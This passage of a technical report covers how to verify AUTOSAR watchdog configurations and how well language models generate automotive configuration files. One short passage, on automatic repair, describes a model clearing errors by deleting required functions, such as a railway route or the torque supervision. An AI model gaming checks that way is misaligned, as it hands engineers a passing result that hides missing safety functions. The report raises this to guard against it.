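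*GapForge* (2026) generates test programs for parts of a compiler that earlier tests have not reached. It revealed 12 failures in GCC 14.3.0 and LLVM 19.1.0, four of them miscompilations. One LLVM error involved nested range checks on an integer, combined with bit masks. Embedded software often uses both, though seldom in such a contrived combination.

Compilers for specialised chips have the same problem. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) reports that Google has resolved more than 142 bugs in the compiler for its TPU chips, which run AI models, and is working on another 103 fixes. Most of the resolved bugs silently produced wrong numbers, but this is partly because the team told its AI agents to look for silent errors rather than crashes.

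These counts grow with the effort people put into the search and don't show how often an ordinary program is affected, so they are not error rates. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) looked at both questions in *Proving the Wrong Program*. They first counted the miscompilations that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026 and that could plausibly affect Rust programs, and found at least 124, or between four and five a month.

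They then built each of 13 existing programs from 10 projects twice, once with a compiler that contained a known bug and once with the same compiler after the fix. In 447 of the 552 program-and-bug pairs that they could build, the two builds were identical byte for byte. In 9 more, only the layout differed. In the other 96, the code differed, but both versions gave the same output for every input they tried. According to Tan and colleagues, Marcozzi and colleagues had found in 2019 that known compiler bugs rarely changed the behaviour of Debian Linux packages either. Known bugs therefore seem to rarely affect ordinary programs, but 13 programs are a small sample, and the tests on the 96 pairs could have missed a difference.

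A mathematical proof can make compiler bugs much rarer. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its translation steps are correct. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert, and none were in the proved parts. Most were in the unproved last step, which writes out the assembly instructions. Even with evidence this strong, users have to know which parts of the tool it covers.

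### Defects in model-based tools

Many engineers design control software as a block diagram in MathWorks' Simulink and generate C code from it. This process is closer to AUTOSAR configuration, where a generator also translates a structured description into C.

*Automatically Finding Bugs in a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain* (Chowdhury, Mohian and colleagues, 2018) reports 8 new confirmed bugs in Simulink, found using random models. A dissertation from the same line of research, *Automated Testing of a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain*, brings the number to 21.

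In *Partition Based Differential Testing for Finding Embedded Code Generation Bugs in Simulink*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues focused on the generated code. They made variants of random 100-block models by grouping some blocks into a subsystem, which should not change a model's behaviour. They generated code from each model and its variant and compared the outputs, counting any difference of more than 0.1% as an inconsistency. In two weeks with Simulink R2022a, they tested 538 variants and found 102 inconsistencies, many of which may have had the same cause. The tests led to 11 confirmed bugs. An ordinary back-to-back test, which compared each random model with its own generated code, found only 60 inconsistencies in 1,248 models.

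Whether a bug matters for a project depends on the values that can occur there. In one of the confirmed bugs, the sine of a number around 1.74 × 10¹⁷ changed after the grouping. No steering angle is that large, and even the correct result would be of little use, because double-precision numbers of that size are 32 apart, more than five full periods of the sine.

Verification tools have defects too. In *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026) tested Simulink Design Verifier, which checks whether a model can ever violate a stated property. They used 2,168 small models covering 10 types of block. With fixed inputs, release R2025b agreed with the Simulink simulator in 96% of cases. Nearly all the failures came with a message that the tool doesn't support infinite numbers, so a user would notice them.

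The researchers then allowed ranges of inputs and compared the tool with a rival one. The two agreed in 90% of cases, and the other 227 cases break down as follows:

| Result of Simulink Design Verifier | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran out of time | 104 |
| "Undecided" | 22 |
| Property declared valid although an infinite value violated it | 101 |

A user would notice the first two results, but not the third. The figures need some caution because the test values were deliberately extreme, one author works for the company that sells the rival tool, and the researchers had corrected that tool until it passed every fixed-input test. But a tool that declares a faulty model valid can lead a team to stop looking for the fault.

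None of these studies tested an AUTOSAR configuration generator. Such a generator mostly copies and converts values, without a compiler's complicated optimisations, so it may well have fewer bugs. But far fewer people use it than GCC, so fewer of its bugs may be found.

### Working with a certified tool that has bugs

A certificate is evidence that an auditor found the vendor's methods and tests adequate, but a certified tool can still produce wrong output. The supplier has to handle known and undiscovered bugs separately.

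Known bugs make it hard to choose a version. If the supplier keeps the build that the auditor examined, it also keeps every bug found since. If it updates, it gets the fixes but also new code, and must check whether the certificate and its own validation still apply. This choice is likely to come up several times over the life of a five-year certificate. The supplier therefore needs a defect list that the vendor keeps updating after release. It can then check whether each new defect affects its own code and settings, and either avoid the problem or install the fix.

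The supplier has to rely on tests and other checks of the output to guard against unknown bugs. Bagnara's loop example showed how tests can miss optimised code. Bagnara also reports that tests with 100% MC/DC coverage of the C source may reach only 50% to 80% in the machine-level code. MC/DC is a strict measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the conditions in a program.

For the watchdog generator, the script that compares the C file with the ARXML file is a simpler check, and it can detect a wrong margin even if nobody has listed the bug that caused it. itemis recommends using such checks first and qualifying a tool only for the errors they could miss.

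## Checking the generated configuration itself

Qualification gives the steering supplier evidence about the watchdog generator in general. The supplier can instead check what the generator wrote for this particular ECU. If the check is thorough enough, it doesn't matter how the generator behaves on other inputs, but the supplier has to repeat the check for every new configuration. Durand (2021), in *Model Checking AUTOSAR Components with CBMC*, points out that software with an ASIL needs to be verified again whenever someone changes, regenerates or reconfigures it.

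The checks compare the configuration with different things, from the rules of the file format to the behaviour of the finished ECU. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

### XML schema and references

An XML schema defines which elements a file may contain and how they may be nested. Checking a file against it quickly reveals a missing closing tag or a misspelled element name. However, AUTOSAR uses the same schema for every module. The schema defines a general element for numerical parameters but doesn't define individual parameters such as WdgMMinMargin, whose name appears only as text inside a reference. A file with the parameter name "WdgMMinMargn" or a margin of 300 can therefore pass the check.

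The next check follows every reference to its destination. It would find the misspelled parameter, because no definition has that name, and a reference to a checkpoint that doesn't exist. It doesn't show whether an existing checkpoint is the right one. Suppose the torque supervision refers to a checkpoint in the logging component, which also runs every 10 milliseconds. The reference is valid and the count is 10 in every window, but the Watchdog Manager is monitoring the wrong component.

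### AUTOSAR, vendor and project rules

A configuration tool then compares the values with the parameter definitions, and a margin of 300 fails this check. The tool can also check how settings relate to each other. For example, AUTOSAR forbids two alive supervisions in the same mode from counting the same checkpoint. Checking this rule would reveal the wrong reference above if the logging checkpoint already had its own supervision.

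Some rules involve more than one module. For example, when the switch WdgMImmediateReset is on, the Watchdog Manager resets the chip directly instead of waiting for the hardware watchdog to do it. The supplier may turn this switch on only if the microcontroller driver's reset function is also on.

AUTOSAR's definitions of active and inactive supervised programs also don't cover every configuration. A program is active in a mode if the mode contains both a reference to the program and at least one supervision for it, and inactive if the mode contains neither. If a mode contains the torque supervision but not the reference, the program fits neither definition, so a checker should report the mode.

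Vector's *Check Your ECU Configuration* says that DaVinci Configurator Classic checks a configuration for completeness, consistency and correctness. "Correctness" here means the absence of invalid mappings, incompatible settings and structural errors, so a configuration can be correct in this sense and still be wrong for the steering. A single command starts the validation, so it is easy to run before every build. MathWorks' *EB tresos Studio and EB tresos AutoCore* describes a similar consistency check in Elektrobit's tool, which also has its own language for verifying parameters.

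Suppliers can add rules of their own. Vector offers a development kit for this purpose. For the torque supervision, two rules would be useful:

- expected count × runnable period = length of the window
- expected count − minimum margin ≥ 1

The first rule detects a count that no longer fits the runnable's period. The second ensures that a window with no reports fails. The team should test each rule on a file that deliberately breaks it, because a rule that doesn't work produces the same empty error list as a working rule does on a good configuration.

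### Comparing the values with the requirement

The checks so far compare the configuration with general rules or with other parts of itself. Someone also has to compare it with the steering requirements. In the example, the ECU has to calculate the torque every 10 milliseconds and reset within 150 milliseconds of the torque runnable's last run.

An engineer can work out the largest acceptable minimum margin, m, from these requirements. If the hardware watchdog takes up to 30 milliseconds to reset the chip, the worst case is

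100 × (1 + 0) + 10 × (m + 1) + 30 ≤ 150

and m can be at most 1. A margin of 2 would pass both project rules and still detect a stopped runnable, but sometimes 10 milliseconds too late.

An engineer who calculates the values before opening the configuration has something to compare it with, whereas a list of "specified values" exported from the configuration tool only repeats the values already in the configuration.

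This comparison can't show that the requirement is right. If the car becomes dangerous after 100 milliseconds with an outdated torque, the error is in the safety analysis, and a configuration that meets the 150-millisecond limit is still unsafe.

### Inspecting the generated C

The next step is to check the generator's output with the script that compares the C file with the ARXML file. A person can compare the dozen or so values behind one requirement by hand.

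Static analysis examines code without running it. Some tools are "sound", meaning they report every possible error of certain kinds, such as an access beyond the end of an array, but may raise false alarms. In an article published by MathWorks, which makes the Polyspace tools, Elektrobit's developers describe using them on their AUTOSAR modules. Polyspace marks lines green if they have no run-time errors and orange if they may have some. One of Elektrobit's modules had a single orange line, so the reviewers knew which line to check.

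A bad configuration can cause memory corruption. AUTOSAR requires the Watchdog Manager to derive the number of its internal counters from the number of supervised programs, modes and supervisions. If a generator reserved five counters for six supervisions, writing to the sixth counter would overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Static analysis can detect this when it examines the module together with the generated data.

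It won't flag a minimum margin of 10, because comparing a count with zero is legal C. To find that fault, an engineer has to state what the code should do. CBMC, the model checker that Durand applied to AUTOSAR components, searches a program's possible runs for one that violates a stated property. The engineer could state that a window with no reports must always fail. Given the generated values, CBMC should then return a count of 0 as a counterexample.

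Execution-time analysis can help check the time budgets. According to Vector (2024), a new method guarantees upper limits on the execution time of Vector's basic software modules. If a task could never need more than 2 milliseconds, a budget of 20 milliseconds would look suspicious. The supplier still needs a limit for its own torque calculation, which Vector can't provide.

### Testing with injected faults

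Finally, testers can run the finished ECU and break something on purpose. To test the torque supervision, they stop the torque runnable and measure how long the ECU takes to reset. This exercises the configuration, the generated code, the compiler's output and the hardware together.

The tester has to stop only the torque runnable and leave everything else running, because freezing all the software might cause a reset even with a minimum margin of 10. The Watchdog Manager regularly sets a counter in the watchdog driver, and the driver decrements it each time it triggers the hardware watchdog. If the Watchdog Manager stops too, the counter runs out and the hardware resets the chip.

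Another supervision may also cause the reset, for instance because a second component was waiting for the torque value. After the restart, testers can call WdgM_GetFirstExpiredSEID to find out which supervised program caused the reset. They also have to repeat the test in every watchdog mode that requires the supervision being tested.

The moment at which the runnable stops makes a large difference. With the correct values, ten reports fall into each window of 100 milliseconds, and the time to detection depends on which of them is the last:

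| Last report before the stop | Time until the Watchdog Manager detects it |
|---|---|
| 1st to 8th in the window | 20 to 100 ms |
| 9th | 110 to 120 ms |
| 10th | 100 to 110 ms |

A single test could easily measure 25 milliseconds, which would suggest a comfortable margin. If the testers stop the runnable at random moments, each test has a one in ten chance of hitting the slowest case, so ten tests would all miss it with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It is better to stop the runnable deliberately after its ninth report.

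### Three faults in the watchdog configuration

The table applies the checks to three faults. All of them are already in the input files, and the generator translates them without error.

| | Period changed, count forgotten | Period and count both changed | Minimum margin too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runnable's period | 20 ms | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Expected count | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Minimum margin | 1 | 1 | 10 |
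| Counts that pass | 9 to 11 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 11 |
| Normal count | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Schema, references, AUTOSAR's rules | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The two project rules | First rule fails | Pass | Second rule fails |
| Comparison with the requirement | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| C file against ARXML file | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Normal operation on the ECU | ECU resets | No reset | No reset |
| Torque runnable stopped on the ECU | ECU resets anyway | ECU resets, sometimes too late | ECU doesn't reset |

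All the watchdog values in the table are within AUTOSAR's permitted ranges. The rules for alive supervision do not require the minimum margin to be smaller than the expected count. They also permit an expected count of 0, which a stopped runnable would meet even with a margin of 0.

The forgotten count is the least dangerous of the three faults. The runnable reports only five times per window, so the Watchdog Manager detects the mismatch as soon as the ECU runs. The supplier will notice the resulting resets long before the car goes on sale. The remaining risk is that someone will stop the resets by changing the expected count to 5.

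That would produce the second fault, in which the watchdog configuration matches a runnable that is too slow. A tool that calculates the expected count from the period would produce this fault automatically. Such a tool prevents stale counts, but it also removes the alarm that a stale count would have raised. Only checking the configuration against the requirement for a calculation every 10 milliseconds reliably reveals the error.

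The test that stops the runnable may also reveal the configuration error, because the test's 150-millisecond limit comes from a requirement. With a period of 20 milliseconds, detection takes 120 to 140 milliseconds if the runnable stops after its fourth report in a window. The hardware watchdog can add up to 30 milliseconds, for a total of up to 170 milliseconds. If the runnable stops at any of the other four positions in the window, the total stays within the limit, so the ECU will usually pass if testers choose the moment at random.

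The second project rule detects the large margin, and so does any test that stops only the torque runnable, regardless of when the stop occurs. The large margin is therefore much easier to find than the second fault, provided someone thinks to check for it.

### Independent checkers

Some vendors supply tools that check generated code separately from the generator. Hammerschmidt's *Autosar runtime environment gets ISO26262 ASIL D certification* describes one for Vector's RTE. Previously, suppliers usually had to qualify the generated RTE for each safety-related project. Vector combines a qualified generator with a tool that analyses the generated code. The tool checks that the RTE's write accesses to memory don't interfere with other software and produces a report that supports the integration test under ISO 26262.

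In *AUTOSAR basic software, certified to ASIL D*, Prophet reports that Vector used special verification methods to cover each user's specific configuration of the basic software. These methods matter because the certified basic software can run in the same memory partition as the safety-related application, which saves the ECU the time of switching between partitions. But the memory protection unit then no longer separates the two, so it wouldn't stop a watchdog configured with too few counters from overwriting the torque data.

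Vector's checker for the generated basic software is the MICROSAR Safe Silence Verifier, and Vector publishes little about how it works. exida, a company that certifies functional safety, assessed Vector's basic software for freedom from interference in memory. The Silence Verifier probably checks for the same property, since "silent" software would not interfere with other programs' memory. A supplier needs the manual to find out which files the tool reads, which modules it covers and which findings an engineer has to judge.

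This kind of memory check would accept all three faults in the table above, because none of them makes the software write to the wrong place in memory. The last column of the table below follows from what each checker compares.

| Checker | Reads | Compares it with | Left for people to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation in DaVinci Configurator Classic | The project's configuration | Rules for completeness, consistency and technical correctness | Whether the values meet the requirement, and whether the generated code contains them |
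| Vector's RTE analysis tool | The generated RTE | The condition that writes to memory must not interfere | Whether each runnable has the right period and receives the right data |
| NXP's comparison for its drivers | Configurations generated from two formats | Each other | Errors that affect both |
| A supplier's own script | The generated C file | Values calculated from the requirement | Whether the requirement is right and the list of values complete |

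A supplier can use its own script alongside a vendor's memory checker. Writing the checker requires detailed knowledge of the vendor's code, while writing the script requires knowing things about the car that the vendor doesn't.

### When the generator and the checker make the same mistake

A second tool helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's error. An error with a single origin that affects both is called a common-cause error, and it can greatly reduce the value of a check. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the generator puts a harmful error into a project, and the checker misses 1 in 20 errors. If the two are independent, the chance of an undetected error is 1 in 20,000. Now suppose that a fifth of the generator's errors come from a parser, the component that reads the input file, and that the checker uses the same parser. The checker misses all of those errors and 1 in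 20 of the others, so the chance becomes

1/1,000 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,200. Even if the checker caught every other error, the chance would fall only to 1 in 5,000.

Shared components are common in configuration tools. In DaVinci Configurator Classic, the graphical editors and the command line both connect to one background process, which Vector calls Config Core. If that process reads a margin of 1 as 10, the editor displays 10, the validation checks 10 and the generator writes 10. Running the validation from the command line instead of the editor therefore doesn't make it independent. Vector also offers AI agents in the same product, so one tool may help write a configuration, validate it and generate the code.

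Two programs with no code in common can still follow the same faulty specification. Suppose one developer copies the faulty sample algorithm from AUTOSAR's watchdog specification into the Watchdog Manager, and another copies it into a simulator for checking configurations. With an expected count of 10, a minimum margin of 3 and a maximum margin of 1, both programs will accept a runnable that reports 12 times, so comparing their results would not reveal the error.

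People can also share a misunderstanding. The specification gives the permitted range as "(Expected - Min Margin; Expected + Max Margin)", and in mathematics round brackets often mean that the limits are excluded. An engineer and a reviewer who both read the range this way would conclude that a minimum margin of 10 is safe, because a count of 0 would lie outside it. However, the sample algorithm includes the limits, and so does the definition of the minimum margin as the number of reports that may be missing, so a count of 0 passes. The same problem can arise if one language model both proposes the values and writes the rules for checking them.

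One remedy is diverse generation, in which a second, separately developed generator processes the same input. The two outputs are seldom identical even when both are correct. For example, one generator may number a group of measurements 1 and the other may number it 2, which is harmless if the rest of the code refers to the group by name. The outputs therefore have to be compared by what their values mean. A second generator for the whole basic software would be expensive and would have to support the first vendor's parameters. A small program that calculates only the values the safety requirements depend on is more realistic.

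The other remedy is to read the values back from the generated code. For the torque supervision, it could work like this:

1. An engineer who did not write the configuration calculates the expected values from the requirement.
2. A small test program includes the generated C file and prints the values for each supervision.
3. A script compares the two lists and reports every difference, including supervisions that are missing from one of them.

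The test program never reads the ARXML file, so an error in the generator's parser can't affect it. The team should build it with a different compiler from the one used for the ECU, or a compiler bug could affect both. The test program can also read the values from the finished executable, so that the check covers the production compiler and linker. For post-build values, it has to read the ECU's memory after they are loaded.

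Reading back the configuration doesn't reveal a mistake if the engineer who calculates the expected values has misunderstood the specification in the same way as the person who wrote the configuration. Both lists would then contain a minimum margin of 10. The test that stops the torque runnable can still reveal the mistake, because it checks whether the ECU actually resets in time.

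## How well language models generate automotive configuration

A language model could produce any of the three watchdog faults described above, including a minimum margin so large that a stopped runnable passes the check. Researchers have tested language models on similar work since 2024, and the number of completely correct attempts ranged from none of 50 in one experiment to all 60 in another. Part of the difference comes from newer models, but much of it comes from how many decisions the researchers left to the model and what they counted as correct.

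An early example is *Synergy of Large Language Model and Model Driven Engineering for Automated Development* by Petrovic, Pan and colleagues (2024). They gave a language model a set of requirements and a metamodel, a formal description of the elements a design may contain and how they may be connected. The language model wrote a design for a vehicle system, and a program checked the design against formal rules before code generation.

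*Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results for AUTOSAR files. It combines checks on the finished files with constrained decoding, which restricts what the model can write as it generates them.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At every step it calculates a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a program selects one, usually from among the highest. Nothing in this procedure prevents a missing bracket, or a word where the file needs a number. Constrained decoding adds a restriction:

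1. An engineer or a program defines the permitted form of the output. For JSON, a common data format, a JSON Schema can state which fields the output must have and which values they may take.
2. The decoding software translates the schema into a grammar and works out from the text so far which tokens may come next.
3. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so that it can't select them.
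4. It selects one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the last two steps until the output is complete.

Suppose the model has just written the name of the minimum margin, and the next token is the word "one" with a probability of 50%, the number 1 with 30% and the number 10 with 20%. If the schema requires an integer from 0 to 255, "one" is excluded and the probabilities of 1 and 10 rise to 60% and 40%. The output will then be a valid integer, but it could still be 10, the wrong value. If the schema permitted only the value 1, the margin would always be right, but only because somebody had already chosen it.

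Ma and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that they ran on two graphics cards. They asked it to describe 20 AUTOSAR application components in JSON, three times each. Every prompt contained the complete schema, but the decoding software enforced it in only some runs.

| | Schema in the prompt only | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Readable as JSON | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
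| Required structure | 45 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Average length | 1,227 tokens | 916 tokens |
| Average time | 13.5 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

The 15 failures came from five components, each of which failed all three times. For three of them, the model wrote a single object where the schema required a list. For the other two, it nested data references at the wrong level. Ma and colleagues had set the model's temperature to 0, which makes the software pick the highest-scoring token every time, so the repetitions added little information. A comparison by component, 15 of 20 against 20 of 20, is therefore more realistic.

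They also repeated the constrained runs and recorded every step. The constraint ruled out the model's top choice at only 516 of 54,942 steps, or 7 to 10 times per output. A few corrections can be enough because each token depends on the ones before it, so a wrong bracket early on can spoil everything after it.

The schemas in this experiment came from the known structure of each component and also specified values. The experiment therefore shows that constrained decoding can keep a small model's output within a predefined structure without slowing the model down. It doesn't show whether the model could have worked out the structure or the values itself.

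### Valid references to the wrong target

The same technique can restrict a reference to targets that exist, but this can turn an obvious error into a hidden one. Suppose an ECU has two checkpoints, /Drive/TorqueCheckpoint and /Motor/LogCheckpoint. The model should refer to the torque checkpoint, but 60% of the time it starts with the wrong package, "/Motor". Without the restriction, it would continue with "/TorqueCheckpoint" in nine out of ten of those cases. When it starts with "/Drive", it always continues correctly.

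| Reference | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| /Motor/TorqueCheckpoint (does not exist) | 54% | 0% |
| /Motor/LogCheckpoint (wrong) | 6% | 60% |
| /Drive/TorqueCheckpoint (right) | 40% | 40% |

The constraint still permits "/Motor" because one valid path, that of the logging checkpoint, starts that way. The model can then only complete that path. It is right no more often than before, but a check that follows references no longer detects any of its errors. If the software instead let the model write freely and retried whenever a reference was invalid, 87% of the accepted references would be right (0.40/0.46).

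These percentages are made up, but Ma and colleagues point out that filtering tokens step by step generally does change the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. For a safety-related reference, a supplier may therefore prefer to take the target directly from the requirement, or to leave the model unconstrained and let the configuration tool reject dead references.

A dead reference can also pass a check that looks only at the file's form. Ma and colleagues showed this with a timing event, which tells the RTE to start a runnable at fixed intervals. They removed one segment from the path between the event and its runnable, and the file still passed validation against AUTOSAR's XML schema. The fault could be found by following the reference or by checking that each periodic runnable had a timing event. If a tool silently skipped such an event, nothing would start the torque runnable.

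The language model restored the missing segment in a single round of repair. In total, Ma and colleagues planted 100 faults in correct files, such as wrong initial values and elements in the wrong order, and the repair procedure restored the original content every time. However, the procedure gave the model the location of each fault and the original task, including the correct values. The experiment therefore tests restoring a known value more than finding the right one.

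### Compact formats

ARXML is a wordy format. The watchdog fragment shown earlier needs about 30 lines for five settings, and a model that writes it directly has to get every tag and path right. It can instead write a shorter form, which a conventional program then expands into ARXML. For the torque supervision, the short form might look like this (the layout is made up):

```json
{
  "name": "TorqueAlive",
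  "checkpoint": "TorqueCheckpoint",
  "expected": 10,
  "minMargin": 1,
  "maxMargin": 1,
  "cycles": 5
}
```

Samy, Moro and Taher (2026) use this approach for the Watchdog Manager in *Automating AUTOSAR BSW Configuration Generation with Fine-Tuned LLMs and a Compact Intermediate Representation*. According to Ma and colleagues, a fine-tuned model (one trained further on examples of the task) writes compact JSON, which a program with fixed rules expands into ARXML. The evaluation covers structure, references, parameters and "semantic" conditions. If the semantic conditions only compare settings with each other, they would still miss a count that fits a runnable with the wrong period.

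This work follows a 2024 study by El-Gnainy and colleagues on AI-assisted AUTOSAR configuration and how to create datasets for it.

The expansion program does the same kind of work as the templates that Sreeram and colleagues wrote for a watchdog driver, and engineers can review it in the same way. It also becomes another tool whose errors can reach the car. If it swapped the two margins, the mistake would affect every configuration, but a test with both margins set to 1 would not reveal it. The team should test the program with two different values, such as 1 and 3.

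### What the 60 successful runs rest on

For their main experiment, Ma and colleagues used gpt-5.6-luna, a commercial model, to produce finished ARXML files. They wrote 20 tasks, partly based on a real project for an RH850 microcontroller. In one of the larger tasks, a component has six data ports and a single runnable that reads three values and writes three every 10 milliseconds. The received data have an initial value of 0 and a timeout of 0.3 seconds. The complete result is seven files, one for the component and six for its interfaces.

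Each task ran three times. All 60 runs passed the acceptance checks, and all 255 files passed the XML schema. The checks also covered 675 references and 2,418 details of the required structure. An average run took 65 seconds and used about 200,000 tokens.

The language model did only part of this work. Ma and colleagues included in each task a structured specification that listed the objects, values and references. In the specification for the component above, the period is 10 milliseconds. A conventional program can insert that number into the file, and the acceptance check then compares the file with the same specification. A match means the program copied the number correctly, but the model may never have had to determine it.

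Ma and colleagues report that the conventional programs applied 1,734 requirements from the specifications before writing the files. The programs also normalised or restored parts of the model's output 527 times, in 49 of the 60 runs. The published success rate is for the whole workflow, so readers can't tell from it how many outputs would have passed without these steps.

Ma and colleagues had prepared 554 checking rules, but only 24 of them completed a check on an actual object. The others had nothing to apply to or lacked the context they needed, so the 60 successes are evidence about roughly 4% of the rules.

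Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an error in a structured specification would end up in both the generated file and the check. If someone had written 20 milliseconds in the specification by mistake, every run could have passed with the wrong period. In the steering project, an engineer would most want help translating a requirements document into exact values, and mistakes in that step are the hardest to detect.

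The design is still sensible, because a program can copy a known period more safely than a language model can rewrite it, and every value the model doesn't choose is one fewer to review. But the result supports a workflow in which people and conventional programs settle most of the values, so quoting it as a 100% success rate for the model would be a mistake.

The tasks also differ from basic software configuration. They follow a 2015 release and concern application components, whose elements are defined in AUTOSAR's public documents. A vendor's own parameters, such as the WdgMSeid container in Sreeram's thesis, appear in far fewer public documents, so a model's training data probably contains little about them.

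It is unknown whether the method saves any work, because Ma and colleagues did not measure the hours people spent on preparation. The preparation included extracting 1,085 rules from an AUTOSAR specification and writing the checkers.

### When the model has to choose the values

The same paper includes an experiment on railway models in which the language model had more to decide. Conventional programs supplied the tracks, switches and physical connections, and the language model filled in the remaining fields, such as which sensors each route depends on. These choices affect one another, and six rules determine which combinations are acceptable.

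| Procedure | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 23 of 72 |
| The model reviews and corrects its own output | 29 of 72 |
| A checker reports the violations, and the procedure rejects harmful changes | 51 of 72 |

Of the 21 runs that still failed at the end, 20 violated the same rule about the signals between neighbouring routes. In 16 of those 20, the procedure rejected the model's proposed repair because it would have broken something that already worked.

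Watchdog settings also depend on one another. The railway result may therefore be a better guide to basic software configuration than the 60 successful AUTOSAR runs, although only an experiment with real ECU settings could confirm this.

Success rates on 24 railway tasks differed widely between two sister models. The model gpt-5.6-luna succeeded 6 times at the first attempt and 13 times with feedback from the checker, while gpt-5.6-terra succeeded 18 and 22 times respectively. A success rate therefore applies to one model and its settings, and a supplier shouldn't assume that it will hold after an update.

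One risk of automatic repair is that a model can often clear an error by removing the function that caused it. In the railway tasks, a model could satisfy a rule by switching off a route that the task required to stay active, so Ma and colleagues compared every repair with the original task. In the steering ECU, deleting the torque supervision would clear every error message about it, and the result would still conform to AUTOSAR's definitions because alive supervisions are optional.

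Lebioda, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Are requirements really all you need?*, gave GPT-4o even less help. The model had to configure CARLA, a driving simulator, from requirements in ordinary language. In one experiment, 33 requirements described a car with sensors similar to a Tesla's. The model wrote 50 configurations with each type of prompt, and automatic tests checked each one.

| Prompt | Tests passed on average | Configurations with no errors |
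|---|---|---|
| Requirements and schema | 81% | 0% |
| The same, with a worked example | 86% | 0% |
| The same, with sample reasoning | 99% | 80% |
| The same, with the requirements shuffled | 89% | 10% |

The configurations averaged 86%, but none was completely correct. The steering supplier needs the figures in the right-hand column because one wrong value can disable the torque supervision. If a model gets each value right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about one in nine sets of 12 values will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11).

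The sample reasoning dealt with the two requirements that had failed most often in the same set of 33, so the 80% is probably higher than a user would get with new requirements. Shuffling the 33 requirements without changing their content reduced the 80% to 10%. Requirements documents aren't always well ordered, so a supplier should test a model with its own documents as they are.

Lebioda and colleagues also report the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. With shuffled requirements, this chance rises from 10% for one attempt to 93% for 20. But this helps only if someone can identify a correct attempt among the 20, and anyone who can do that already knows most of the answer.

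The kind of requirement mattered too. Lebioda and colleagues distinguish direct requirements, which give the value of a parameter, from indirect ones, which call for a conversion. Abstract requirements depend on information from elsewhere. Applied to the torque supervision, the three kinds would be:

| Kind | Requirement | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Allow one missing report | Set the minimum margin to 1 |
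| Indirect | Use a window of 100 milliseconds | Divide by the supervision cycle of 20 milliseconds and enter 5 |
| Abstract | Reset within 150 milliseconds of the last run | Find the runnable's period and the hardware watchdog's timeout, then calculate the margin |

GPT-4o handled direct requirements well even in long lists, but got worse at the other two kinds as the lists grew. Splitting a list into groups and processing each one separately kept the average score high but barely raised the share of completely correct configurations, because abstract requirements still caused errors. GPT-4o is several generations old, and current models would probably score higher. However, safety-related settings tend to depend on abstract requirements, so a supplier that tests a newer model should report its results for those requirements separately.

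### Finding dependencies between modules

*A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* (Hammad, Moro and Taher, 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to draft safety analyses for basic software modules. The system needs information about which modules depend on each other before it can describe how a failure in one affects another.

Their method, retrieval-augmented generation, looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. The documents here are AUTOSAR's 128 specifications for the 2025 release. Hammad and colleagues tested three versions on 15 modules with 95 documented dependencies:

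| Version | Found | Missed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without documents | 33 | 62 | 89 |
| Search for passages with similar meaning | 41 | 54 | 0 |
| Exact selection by module name, then a check for evidence | 95 | 0 | 0 |

Without the documents, the model listed more nonexistent dependencies than real ones. Searching the documents by meaning eliminated these errors but often returned the wrong passages, because modules such as Can, CanIf and CanSM have similar names and functions. Selecting passages by the module's exact name solved this. The system also rejects a request for analysis unless the specifications show a connection between the modules, such as a call from one to the other. In a separate trial, it rejected 12 of 47 requests.

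The perfect score has limited meaning, because the 95 reference answers came from the same specifications that the system searches. Two of the dependencies came from rules that Hammad and colleagues had written for them, so the search itself found at most 93. Three safety engineers at a supplier found the drafts useful, though they reviewed them informally during their daily work. They noticed that the system had missed dependencies through shared memory and interrupts, which are typical routes for interference between software elements.

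Hammad and colleagues accept such gaps because they consider an invented dependency worse than a missed one. For a safety analysis, a missed dependency seems worse, because it can leave a route to a dangerous failure unexamined, while an invented one takes an engineer some time to investigate.

The drafts need review even where the dependency exists. In one of them, a slow write to non-volatile memory prevents the Watchdog Manager from storing its checkpoints during a supervision cycle. Alive supervision counts reports in working memory, so a slow write wouldn't normally delay it, though Hammad and colleagues present this failure as a subtle finding. A reviewer would have to find out whether the product stores checkpoints in non-volatile memory.

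Many dependencies that matter for the steering also lie outside AUTOSAR's specifications. For example, a system would have to search the project's own files to link the expected count to the runnable's period. According to Hammad and colleagues, a 2025 thesis by Mohamed and others comes closer to this task because it uses retrieval to validate configuration changes during code review.

### What each study counted as correct

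The success rates are hard to compare because each study had its own definition of a correct result.

| Study | Task | Counted as correct | Safety-related settings | Test on an ECU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | AUTOSAR application components | Passes the schema, reference checks and applicable rules, and matches the structured specification | Some periods and timeouts, already in the specification | No |
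| Samy and colleagues | Watchdog Manager configuration | Meets structural, reference, parameter and semantic conditions | Yes | None mentioned by Ma and colleagues |
| Hammad and colleagues | Dependencies between basic software modules | Matches a list taken from the specifications | No, it analyses modules and sets no values | No |
| Lebioda and colleagues | Sensors and test scenarios for a simulator | Passes automatic tests | No | No, only a simulator |

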